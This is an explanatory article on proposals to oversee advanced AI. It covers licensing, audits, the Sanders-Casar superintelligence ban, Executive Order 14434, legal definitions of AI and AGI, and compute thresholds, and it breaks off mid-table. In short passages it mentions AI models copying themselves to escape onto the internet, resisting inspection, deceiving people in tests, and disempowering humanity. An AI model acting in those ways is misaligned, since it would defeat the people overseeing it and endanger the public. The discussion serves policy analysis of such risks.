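# Proposals for international oversight of advanced AI and the problem of defining the technology

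## What an oversight proposal consists of

Proposals for the oversight of advanced AI would give public authorities a say over who may build the most capable general-purpose AI models and on what terms. Some would work through national law, while others would need a treaty and a new international body. Researchers, campaigners, legislators and AI companies have made such proposals since 2023. The proposals differ widely in strictness, but most rely on legal tools that governments already use for medicines, nuclear plants and company accounts. "Advanced AI" is a loose term for whatever AI is most capable at the time, not a legal category.

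### Models, chips and computing power

The AI models these plans target are very large mathematical functions. A model takes in text, images or sound as numbers and produces an output, such as the next word of a sentence. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start as random values. In training, a program gives the model a passage of text, has it predict the next fragment, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After trillions of predictions, the model can write, translate and program. Developers then train it further on worked examples and graded answers so that it follows instructions but refuses some of them. The finished weights are stored in a file, so anyone who copies that file has the model.

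Training on this scale takes thousands of specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100, wired together in a data centre that supplies power and cooling. Engineers count the work in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of them roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the speed at which a chip performs them. Take an invented company, Larkfield, that rents 10,000 H100 chips for 100 days. Each chip has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, and if the run achieves 40 per cent of that, the total is

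10,000 chips × (4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Larkfield can work out this figure before training starts, but it cannot predict what the model will be able to do. This is much of the reason computing power appeals to people who draft rules.

The public usually uses AI models as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, combines a model with an interface, standing instructions, filters and tools such as web search. The same model can be built into a harmless product or a dangerous one, and its developer does not always decide which. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, the AI researcher Gary Marcus gave the example of Auto-GPT, which outside programmers wrote within weeks of OpenAI's release of plug-ins for ChatGPT, and which gave the model access to source code and the internet (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*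 (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) explains that new prompting techniques, extra software or a little further training can raise a model's abilities after release, so a regulator may clear a model and later find that it should have been placed above the regulatory threshold.

### The parts of a scheme

An oversight scheme has five parts: the thing it covers, the rule, the authority, the checking and the sanction.

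An oversight proposal can cover models, products, uses, companies or chips, and what it misses depends on that choice. A rule about products on sale would miss a model that Larkfield kept for its own engineers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to look at the whole company, because they argue that risk comes from software, computing hardware and management practices acting together, and that a model can do harm without reaching a customer.

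The rule can forbid something, allow it under certain conditions or only require information, and it can apply before training, before release or after release. The authority may be a ministry, a new regulator, an international agency or a private body under public supervision. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the US non-profit board that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

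Drafters tend to leave checking and sanctions until last, although a rule has little effect without them. US law requires sponsors of clinical trials to record the results in a federal database, and sponsors who report late can be fined thousands of dollars a day. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55 per cent of the sampled trials broke the reporting rules, yet officials had avoided punishing anyone.

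### One company under five kinds of rule

Under a law that requires a licence for training, Larkfield would need an authority's approval before beginning its 100-day run. It would submit its plans, security measures and risk assessment, and the authority could refuse the licence, attach conditions, or later revoke it. If the law required a licence only for release, Larkfield could train the model without one and keep it in-house, where someone might steal it. The law also has to specify which updates are large enough to need a new application, because developers revise their models often.

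Registration requires far less. Larkfield files a form with its name, the size and design of the model, and the data and computing power used to train it. It may pay a fee and it reports later changes, but it can go ahead with the run without government approval. Failure to file can still bring heavy penalties. Guha and colleagues note, for example, that a wilful violation of the US law on foreign agents carries up to five years in prison.

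In practice, a rule works as a licensing requirement if a company needs approval before it acts, and the rule's official label is a poor guide to whether it does. US pesticide "registration", for example, is effectively a licence because it involves a cost-benefit evaluation and an approval. A disclosure rule can also become so expensive to meet that it works as a ban on small developers.

For certification, Larkfield asks a qualified body to check its model or its management against a published standard and issue a certificate if they conform. The law may require the certificate, or customers and insurers may refuse to deal with Larkfield without one. Either way, someone must first write the standard. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), no technical standard or certification regime for AI had been widely adopted by March 2026.

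An audit produces a finding but does not grant permission. Larkfield's own staff, a customer or an independent outsider may carry it out, but only the outsider's report gives the public much reason for trust. Brundage and colleagues would have Larkfield let outside auditors interview staff and examine its training records, its allocation of computing power and the model's internals. Their proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company chooses to tell auditors. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. A change to the model or to the software around it can also make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Auditors also need something definite to measure. New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of hiring software,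 then twice delayed enforcement while companies asked what such an audit had to contain.

Under a voluntary commitment, Larkfield publishes a promise, such as not to release a model that fails certain tests. It writes the tests itself and can change them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 was such a promise, and Guha and colleagues observe that a legislature could easily turn it into a licence with an audit. Actual bills combine these tools. The framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 included registration, licences, incident reports and audits, all under one independent body.

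### Where the demand came from

Calls for this kind of control predate the public alarm of spring 2023. In February 2023, a paper from the foresight organisation the Millennium Project, *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* (Glenn, 2023), proposed licences and a treaty for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual tasks. Glenn argued that governments should start at once, because a treaty might take ten or twenty years to negotiate and ratify, and some experts expected AGI in about that time.

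The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* brought the idea to a far larger audience on 22 March 2023. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They also wanted new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, and liability for harm. They cited OpenAI's own statement that independent review before future training runs might become important "at some point", and argued that this point had come.

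On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a US or global agency should license the most powerful AI systems, as PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported. The law firm Pillsbury listed Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who backed a federal agency. Six days after the hearing, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and two colleagues, proposed an international inspectorate for AI that would far exceed AGI. The inspectorate would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with voluntary adoption by companies as a first step. Each of the four texts lacks detail on some parts of an oversight scheme.

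| | Glenn, February | Future of Life Institute, March | Altman at the Senate, 16 May | OpenAI, 22 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AGI and its uses | Training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | Efforts above "a certain scale of capabilities" | Efforts above a threshold of capability or computing power |
| Rule | Licence, conditional on an audit | Pause of at least six months | Licence, plus tests before release | Safety standards, limits on deployment, security levels |
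| Authority | Seven models compared, none adopted | Laboratories, then governments | New agency | International authority |
| Checking | Audit software attached to the AGI, running continuously | A "public and verifiable" pause, method open | Independent audits | Inspections, audits, tracking of computing power and energy |
| Sanction | Automatic off-switch; a role for Interpol | Government moratorium | Loss of the licence | None named |

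GPT-4 is the only specific reference point in the coverage row, and the signatories did not say how to measure "more powerful". Altman was even less specific when Senator Mazie Hirono asked him what a licensing scheme would look like. He said that licences were not for what models could do at the time but would be needed on the way to AGI, and nobody has defined when such a scheme would take effect.

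### The risks that proposers cite

Misuse is the most concrete of them. Glenn cites an experiment in which a pharmaceutical company used its drug-discovery program, MegaSyn, to search for poisons and found 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours. Most oversight plans would have trouble covering this case, because MegaSyn was a specialised program running on the company's own server, and a rule about giant training runs would not have applied to it. In another much-quoted exercise, from 2023, chatbots gave students without scientific training the names of four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Guha and colleagues are sceptical of this exercise because they found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. Their comparison weakens the early evidence but cannot show how much later models add to what is already public.

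OpenAI and the signatories of the pause letter worry more about loss of human control. Glenn describes a system that keeps rewriting its own code, and asks whether anyone could inspect an AGI that resisted inspection. Altman's example of a test for dangerous capabilities was whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the open internet. Controls at release come too late for this danger, so the people who fear it want continuous checks and rules on training.

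The argument for going beyond national law rests on the third concern, rivalry between companies and between states. Glenn recalls a warning by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that developers in a race may cut corners on safety. At the hearing, Durbin pointed out that a US agency, however good, would have no power over what arrived from abroad. Altman answered that the United States had leverage through the chip supply chain and could use it to bring other countries into common standards.

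### The case against

Many critics accept that AI can do harm but object to broad control of the technology itself. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the same hearing that the law should regulate uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and that existing agencies could start immediately. Hirono doubted that uses could be separated, since the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud.

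Guha and colleagues cite a precedent from 2010, when the announcement of a synthetic life form led to a congressional hearing and to fears of home-made plagues that did not come true. They infer that legislators should ask whether a given rule would reduce a given harm, and suggest that tighter control of laboratories and raw materials might do more against bioweapons than control of language models. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a US think tank, argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that even developers with full access to their own models cannot eliminate false answers, so a government certificate of safety would give false comfort. This is a good argument against promising complete safety, but a weaker one against a licence meant to screen out the worst cases, and AEI concedes that vetting can reduce some risks.

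Glenn answered the complaint that regulation comes too soon by arguing that international rules take a decade or more to build, so they cannot stifle early work. This holds for treaties, but a national licensing law could bind companies much sooner.

The other main objection concerns market power. A large company can absorb the cost of approval, but a start-up may not be able to. AEI remarks that this is why economists were less surprised than others to see Altman asking for licences. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that licensing could also impede useful safety research by groups with little money. The evidence comes from other industries. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new medicine to market, though that covers research and trials as well as approval. They also report that licensing improved the quality of service in some health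 professions. The rule would burden firms just above the threshold most, while the added burden may be modest for the very largest developers. At an assumed two dollars per chip-hour, Larkfield's run costs $48 million before any regulatory costs.

OpenAI proposed exempting companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" from licences and audits, but its post gave no figure for the threshold, in either capability or computing power. Guha and colleagues doubt that such a threshold would remain effective. Small models keep catching up with the abilities of larger ones, so a fixed limit on computing power would miss more and more of the models it was meant to cover. Lowering the limit would bring in the small developers whom the exemption was supposed to protect.

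## How laws and proposals define AI, AGI and superintelligence

OpenAI's proposed exemption for developers below "a significant capability threshold" requires someone to decide what to measure. The statutes now in force mostly avoid that decision by describing what AI software does, in terms that cover far more than advanced AI. Researchers judge whether AGI has arrived by comparing machines with people, but they disagree about which comparison to use. Proposals to ban superintelligence use similar comparisons and also describe the harm a system could do.

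### Statutory definitions of AI

The main US definition is in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, codified at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). It covers any machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" (quoted in Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Under the statute, such a system perceives an environment, builds a model of it by automated analysis, and uses the model to formulate options.

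Other official texts use this definition. A January 2025 presidential order on a national AI action plan, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, refers to it. The North Dakota Legislative Council (2026) cites it in a July memo for state legislators. The memo also lists speech recognition and online customer-service agents as common uses of "artificial narrow intelligence", meaning AI trained for specific tasks.

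Congress took the wording almost unchanged from a 2019 recommendation by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition to say that an AI system has "explicit or implicit" objectives and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, follows the revised version closely. US law still refers to objectives that people define. Read strictly, that phrase leaves out a system that has drifted towards goals nobody gave it, although such systems are part of the fear of losing control of AI. A court would probably reject that reading, since people still chose how to train the system, but the OECD's change removes the doubt.

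A small business shows how much ordinary software these definitions reach. Suppose a bakery uses five programs.

| The bakery's program | Main sentence of the US definition, read literally | EU definition, read with the Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that multiplies prices by quantities | Outside | Outside |
| Rule that orders flour when fewer than 20 bags remain | Inside, because it makes a decision | Outside, because people wrote the whole rule |
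| Sales forecast equal to the average of the past 12 weeks | Inside, because it makes a prediction | Outside, as a simple prediction |
| Spam filter trained on old emails | Inside | Inside |
| ChatGPT, for writing menus | Inside | Inside |

The US statute's additional sentence about perceiving and modelling might exclude the flour rule from the definition of AI. It is less clear that it would exclude the forecast, because an average of past sales is a model of demand, though a crude one.

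The EU column depends on guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025. They exclude systems that only follow rules written by people, basic data processing, simple statistical predictions and older rule-of-thumb methods. One of the Commission's examples of an excluded system is a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with a hand-written formula. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and they leave some cases unclear. For instance, they count spam detection as AI but list logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, among the established methods that can fall outside the definition. Engineers can build good spam filters with logistic regression, so two filters that do the same job might be classified differently.

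A definition this broad does little harm when it only determines which systems a law might cover. Most duties under the EU's AI Act depend on further tests, such as whether an employer uses the system to choose between job applicants. A broad definition causes problems when a heavy rule applies to everything it covers. If a statute required a licence for all "artificial intelligence" as defined in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), a bakery would need approval before using a program to order flour. The US, OECD and EU definitions do not distinguish that program from the most capable model in the world, so anyone who wants to regulate only advanced AI needs another test.

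### Measuring AI against people

*Levels of AGI*, published by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind in November 2023, set out an influential scale for AGI. It rates a system's performance separately from its generality, so a chess engine can get the top performance rating and still count as narrow. The lowest level for general AI is "Emerging", which is roughly the level of an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. "Expert" and "Virtuoso" correspond to the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a superintelligence outperforms everyone.

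Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 at the lowest level. No public system had reached the Competent level, which they said matched most earlier ideas of AGI, as Aguilera Briones (2026) recounts in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. Those placements are now out of date, but the percentiles are still useful to anyone drafting a law, because "human-level" can mean the median skilled adult or the best person alive, and a wide range of AI capability lies between the two.

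In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors proposed a test that yields a single score. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI*, takes a well-educated adult as the yardstick. To decide what to test, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that underlies many intelligence tests. The ten domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth ten points:

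AGI score = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀, where each s lies between 0 and 10.

A score of 100 means that the system matches a well-educated adult in every domain. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, nine points for general knowledge, and none for storing long-term memories. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the scores describe the state of AI in 2025.

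Equal weights make the total easy to read, but the total can hide a serious weakness. A model with full marks in nine domains and none for storing memories would score 90, although it could not remember a client from one week to the next. A law that applied at 90 points, or at human parity in most domains, would cover this model, but one that required parity in all ten would not. The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so it cannot measure how far a system exceeds human ability, which a rule on superintelligence would need.

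The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and objects to measuring performance instead. His test, ARC-AGI, is a set of puzzles designed so that memorised knowledge helps little. People find the puzzles easy, but the best entry in the 2025 competition, which tightly limited contestants' computing power, solved 24 per cent of the private set.

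Aguilera Briones argues that the DeepMind scale, the Hendrycks score and Chollet's puzzles measure three different quantities. If so, better evidence about AI systems will not by itself settle whether AGI has arrived. The paper tests this on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under the DeepMind scale, Hendrycks's psychological profile or Chollet's learning-efficiency test. Economic definitions, which depend on whether AI can replace workers, could not settle the claim without evidence from the labour market.

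Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise shows that the measures can disagree but doesn't establish how the systems of late 2026 would score. A system that outperformed everyone at everything, including learning, would pass all the measures. Their disagreement matters most before that point, which is when oversight proposals are meant to take effect.

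Small changes of wording can greatly change the same experts' forecasts. In a survey that Aguilera Briones cites, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but they gave full automation of labour a 50% chance only by 2116. Both forecasts look very late now, but they are 69 years apart even though the two descriptions sound almost alike.

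A phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things open: which people, which tasks, and under what conditions. Whoever settles them also decides when a rule that uses the phrase takes effect. Aguilera Briones therefore wants any proposed definition to come with an account of who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may change it. A company's definition can be right even if the company profits from it, but it resembles a safety standard written by the firm that has to obey it. When OpenAI released a new model, Astra, on 3 September 2026, no public body was responsible for judging whether it was AGI. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it might be powerful enough to qualify, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

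### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On the same day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would have made the definition of superintelligence a matter of criminal law. Their first public document, a short summary titled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave two tests for superintelligence, and a system had to meet only one of them.

The bill's comparison with people covered AI that could "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over a broad range of domains or tasks, and AI that someone could easily modify to do so. AGI usually means AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, so the bill would have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence. If Brockman was right about Astra, OpenAI released a system that the ban would have covered on the day the sponsors announced it. The clause on easy modification would also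 have required developers to judge what other people might later make of a model, because a model's abilities can grow after release.

The full bill followed on 23 September, apparently with a narrower definition. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the target as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and the Associated Press's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also describe a system that "exceeds" people. On these accounts, a system that only equals people no longer meets the definition.

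The change may achieve less than it seems to, because its effect depends on which people the system has to exceed. A model could surpass an average adult in most domains long before it could replace a good engineer or doctor. Even a Competent system on the DeepMind scale, which does at least as well as half of skilled adults, does better than most of the general public. The ban would start far later if the system had to exceed the best human expert in each field. "Most domains" is also ambiguous, since the count depends on how someone divides up human ability. Mathematics is one of ten domains in the Hendrycks score, but a university would divide it into a dozen.

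The bill also has parts that do not depend on the word "superintelligence":

- **What it would prohibit.** The ban on developing or deploying superintelligence would be permanent. A separate pause would stop work on advanced AI, which a summary of the bill defines by training compute of 10^25 operations or more, until a new department has its staff and its rules. Larkfield's 100-day run, at 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, would have to wait.
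- **What it would create.** A Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of expert advisers, would monitor the most capable systems and supervise both the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. After the pause, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would submit its plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment.
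- **How it would punish.** People who broke or evaded the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. The September summary compares this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and it threatens companies with the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls for the same purpose.

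Casar also pointed to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions, and reports that the bill bans AI that displays them. Stan, however, describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for. Researchers have already caught AI models deceiving people in tests, so a ban on that trait could cover products that millions of people use, while a watch list would only guide the department's monitoring. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) takes the stricter reading and argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. Casar addressed such concerns at the launch by saying that the bill would not pause all AI and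 by praising AI's potential in medicine.

Some people who share the sponsors' fears also object. Gary Marcus asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023 and still wants one. He could accept a temporary pause, even one of several years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) he opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. The post, dated 3 September, responds to the "match or exceed" wording, but the later bill kept the ban permanent. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors and asked for "a more measured approach".

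Employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, supported the bill. But Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, where much milder AI bills have struggled. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again asked Congress for a pause and a ban.

### Definitions by what a system could do to people

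The second test in the Sanders-Casar bill covers AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how it compares with human performance. The early summary counted "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as a form of disempowerment. Destroying humanity is an extremely high bar, but a programme that ran an effective disinformation campaign could arguably undermine a government.

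Unlike a score on mathematics problems, a test of this kind describes the danger that worries the drafters, but it is very hard to apply. Nobody can run the experiment, so an examiner has to infer the answer from smaller tests, such as whether a model can break into a computer network or hide its intentions. The answer also depends on the world outside the model. A system that could shut down a country's power grid this year might fail next year with the same weights because engineers had repaired the grid.

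The idea has spread beyond the US Congress to the UK, where the MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The most carefully worked-out version is in a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Article II of the treaty defines superintelligence as AI so superhuman in cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

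The treaty faces the same problem of proof and addresses it with a presumption. If developers exceed the limits in Article IV without explicit authorisation from the treaty's new agency, the parties must assume that the developers aim to create superintelligence. Inspectors would then need to establish only that the developers exceeded the limits and lacked permission. They would not have to predict what the finished model could do or find out what its makers intended.

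Suppose Larkfield trains a large weather model without permission and passes the limit. The treaty would treat the project as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if Larkfield had no interest in doing so and the model could not harm anyone. *Article II* contains no procedure for rebutting this presumption. That is harsh on Larkfield, but if a company could escape by claiming a harmless purpose, every company would claim one, and the dispute would return to the question that nobody can test. In practice, the treaty's harshness would depend on how readily the agency authorised ordinary work.

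The same article extends control to "dangerous AI activities", which substantially raise the risk of superintelligence and include early steps towards it. Its definition of AI is wider than the one in US law. It covers computer systems that perform tasks requiring planning or learning, or that take actions "in physical, social or cyber domains", which probably includes robot vacuum cleaners. This breadth matters little, because the treaty's practical limits apply to quantities of chips and computation. However, "AI chips" still needs a more precise definition in an annex, according to notes in the text.

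| | Sanders-Casar, summary of 3 September | Sanders-Casar, bill of 23 September as reported | Draft treaty, Article II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | Matches or exceeds them across a broad range of tasks | Exceeds them in most domains or tasks | Superhuman enough to meet the harm test |
| Harm test | Could disempower humanity, including by undermining the US government | Could destroy or disempower humanity | Could destroy humanity |
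| How the tests combine | Either is enough | Either is enough | A single test |
| Substitute for direct proof | Ease of modification | Precursor traits | Presumption from unauthorised work above a limit |

### Executive Order 14434

While Sanders and Casar were trying to reserve the word "superintelligence" for something they thought nobody should build, President Trump applied it to AI in general. Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September, directs federal departments and agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. A week earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake".

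The order justifies the new name by the abilities of "today's frontier systems", but its definition covers everything that 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) already defined as artificial intelligence, because it adopts that section by reference. For a federal agency, the bakery's spam filter therefore now counts as Super Intelligence, and on a literal reading its flour rule does too.

The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording until someone amends them, so companies have the same duties under federal AI rules as before. Wiley sees a practical risk in the growing difference between federal terms and those used in state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance programmes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary federal guidance on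 AI, has announced that it is updating its communications to include the new term “super intelligence”.

Another part of the order could lead to a larger change. It directs the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose legislation that would define Super Intelligence in federal law and possibly change the existing definition of AI. Only Congress could enact these changes. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a 60-day deadline for the proposal, which *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026) places at 28 November. No draft appears to have been made public by early December, though Kratsios may have delivered one privately, since the order requires him to send the president a proposal but not to publish it. On 6 December, Giella still defined the new term using the old statutory wording.

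Agencies have followed the order unevenly. On its page about Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, the State Department calls the initiative its flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, but six of the 12 projects it listed from one office have "AI" in their descriptions. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term whatever the federal government calls the technology. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that has reached or is close to superintelligence.

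Legislators can avoid confusion by defining "superintelligence" in each bill, as Sanders and Casar do. A statute that prohibited it without a definition would be much more dangerous now than before, because the defendant and the prosecutor could each cite official or customary usage, and the two usages differ on whether the law covers the whole software industry. International negotiators have a similar problem, since an American offer to discuss limits on "Super Intelligence" could concern a few laboratories or every company that uses software to forecast sales.

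### Disagreement about the technology itself

Sarosh Nagar argues in Foreign Policy's *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (2026) that confusion about what AI is helps explain why international action on it has been weak. Most governments say they want some form of coordination, but the commitments from the AI summit in India are voluntary, and enforcement of those from the earlier summit in Seoul has been shaky. Nagar attributes part of the problem to vocabulary, since some people use "AI" for chatbots, others for future systems beyond human ability, and others for commonplace statistical software. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Nagar cites, liken this to having only the word "vehicle" for every means of transport.

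Nagar puts more weight on the disagreement over how much AI will change and how soon, which shared definitions would not resolve. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a "nontrivial but modest" effect on the economy, mainly in some white-collar work and over decades. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to transform nearly every part of the economy and society within a short time. A government that agrees with Acemoglu has little reason to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres, while one that agrees with Amodei may consider inspectors the minimum it should ask for.

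The usual reply is that governments understand one another well enough but want different things. The EU considers it in its interest to regulate frontier models, while the United States prefers light regulation. Nagar accepts that interests and values play a part, but thinks most writers neglect beliefs about the technology.

The statutory definitions are evidence against the view that policy disagreements come from differences in vocabulary. The United States and the EU have adopted very different policies, even though both took their legal definitions of AI from the OECD and the two texts differ by only a few phrases. Recent American statements also fit an explanation based on national interests, since the country that believes it is winning has the most to lose from a common limit. Trump told the UN in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that the United States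 was well ahead of China and intended to stay there. A day later Kratsios told the Security Council that governments should not create new international structures that could hold back innovation.

Nagar's deeper point still holds despite this evidence, because interests depend partly on beliefs. Refusing a treaty to protect a lead in AI makes sense only if AI is very valuable, and giving up that lead for a treaty makes sense only if AI is very dangerous. But agreeing on how much AI will change would not be enough to produce agreement on policy. Trump and Sanders both speak of superintelligence as a technology that will decide a great deal, but Trump says that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", while Sanders wants Trump to agree with China's president, Xi Jinping, that nobody may build it.

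## Computing-power thresholds as a substitute for a definition

Nobody can yet show at what point an AI model becomes superintelligent, so most laws and treaty drafts on advanced AI apply to models trained with more than a certain number of computing operations. Anyone with the records of a training run can calculate how many operations it used. The threshold can stand in for a definition because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable.

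Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, defend using computing-power thresholds in place of a definition, although they call computing power an indirect proxy for risk. They argue that a count of operations is objective and lets a regulator step in before there is a finished model to test. They also warn that tests for dangerous capabilities can miss failures that nobody thought to look for. A count of operations avoids that problem only because it does not measure the model's behaviour.

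### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate the total from the model's design alone. The standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (mainly the model's adjustable weights) and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which it trains. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. They perform about four more to work out how each parameter should change. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes

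6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26. It is almost exactly what Larkfield's 10,000 chips would deliver in 100 days. An auditor can compare the two figures because one comes from the model's design and the other from the chips. If Larkfield declared a model half that size, it would have to account for the rest of the chips' time.

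Counting operations is more complicated in practice. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then includes only the parameters in use. If the example model used a tenth of its parameters, its training would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and it would fall below the EU's threshold, although the file of weights would be just as large. Chips can also do some of the work with whole numbers instead of floating-point ones, so California's law counts both kinds of operation. An engineer with access to the records can usually settle these accounting disputes, but no records would let them determine whether a system beats people in "most domains".

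### The lines in law and in the proposals

The EU uses two computing-power thresholds. Under guidelines from 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, as the European Commission's *Article 51* sets out.

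California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. According to the text on CounselStack, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The law also covers a developer that has started a run and intends to pass the threshold, so it can apply before training is finished. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses much the same test. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both statutes with a similar one in Illinois.

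| Rule | Training compute | What a model above the line is | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2025 | 10^23 FLOP | A general-purpose model | It can generate language |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to pose a systemic risk | The provider may contest this |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | A frontier model | Extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 operations | A frontier model | Revenue above $500 million |

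None of these laws forbids a model because of its size, but several international proposals would. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give numerical thresholds. One is by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Another, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. The other two, both from 2025, are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute.

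| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Ban on processing speed above | Licence or monitoring of speed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
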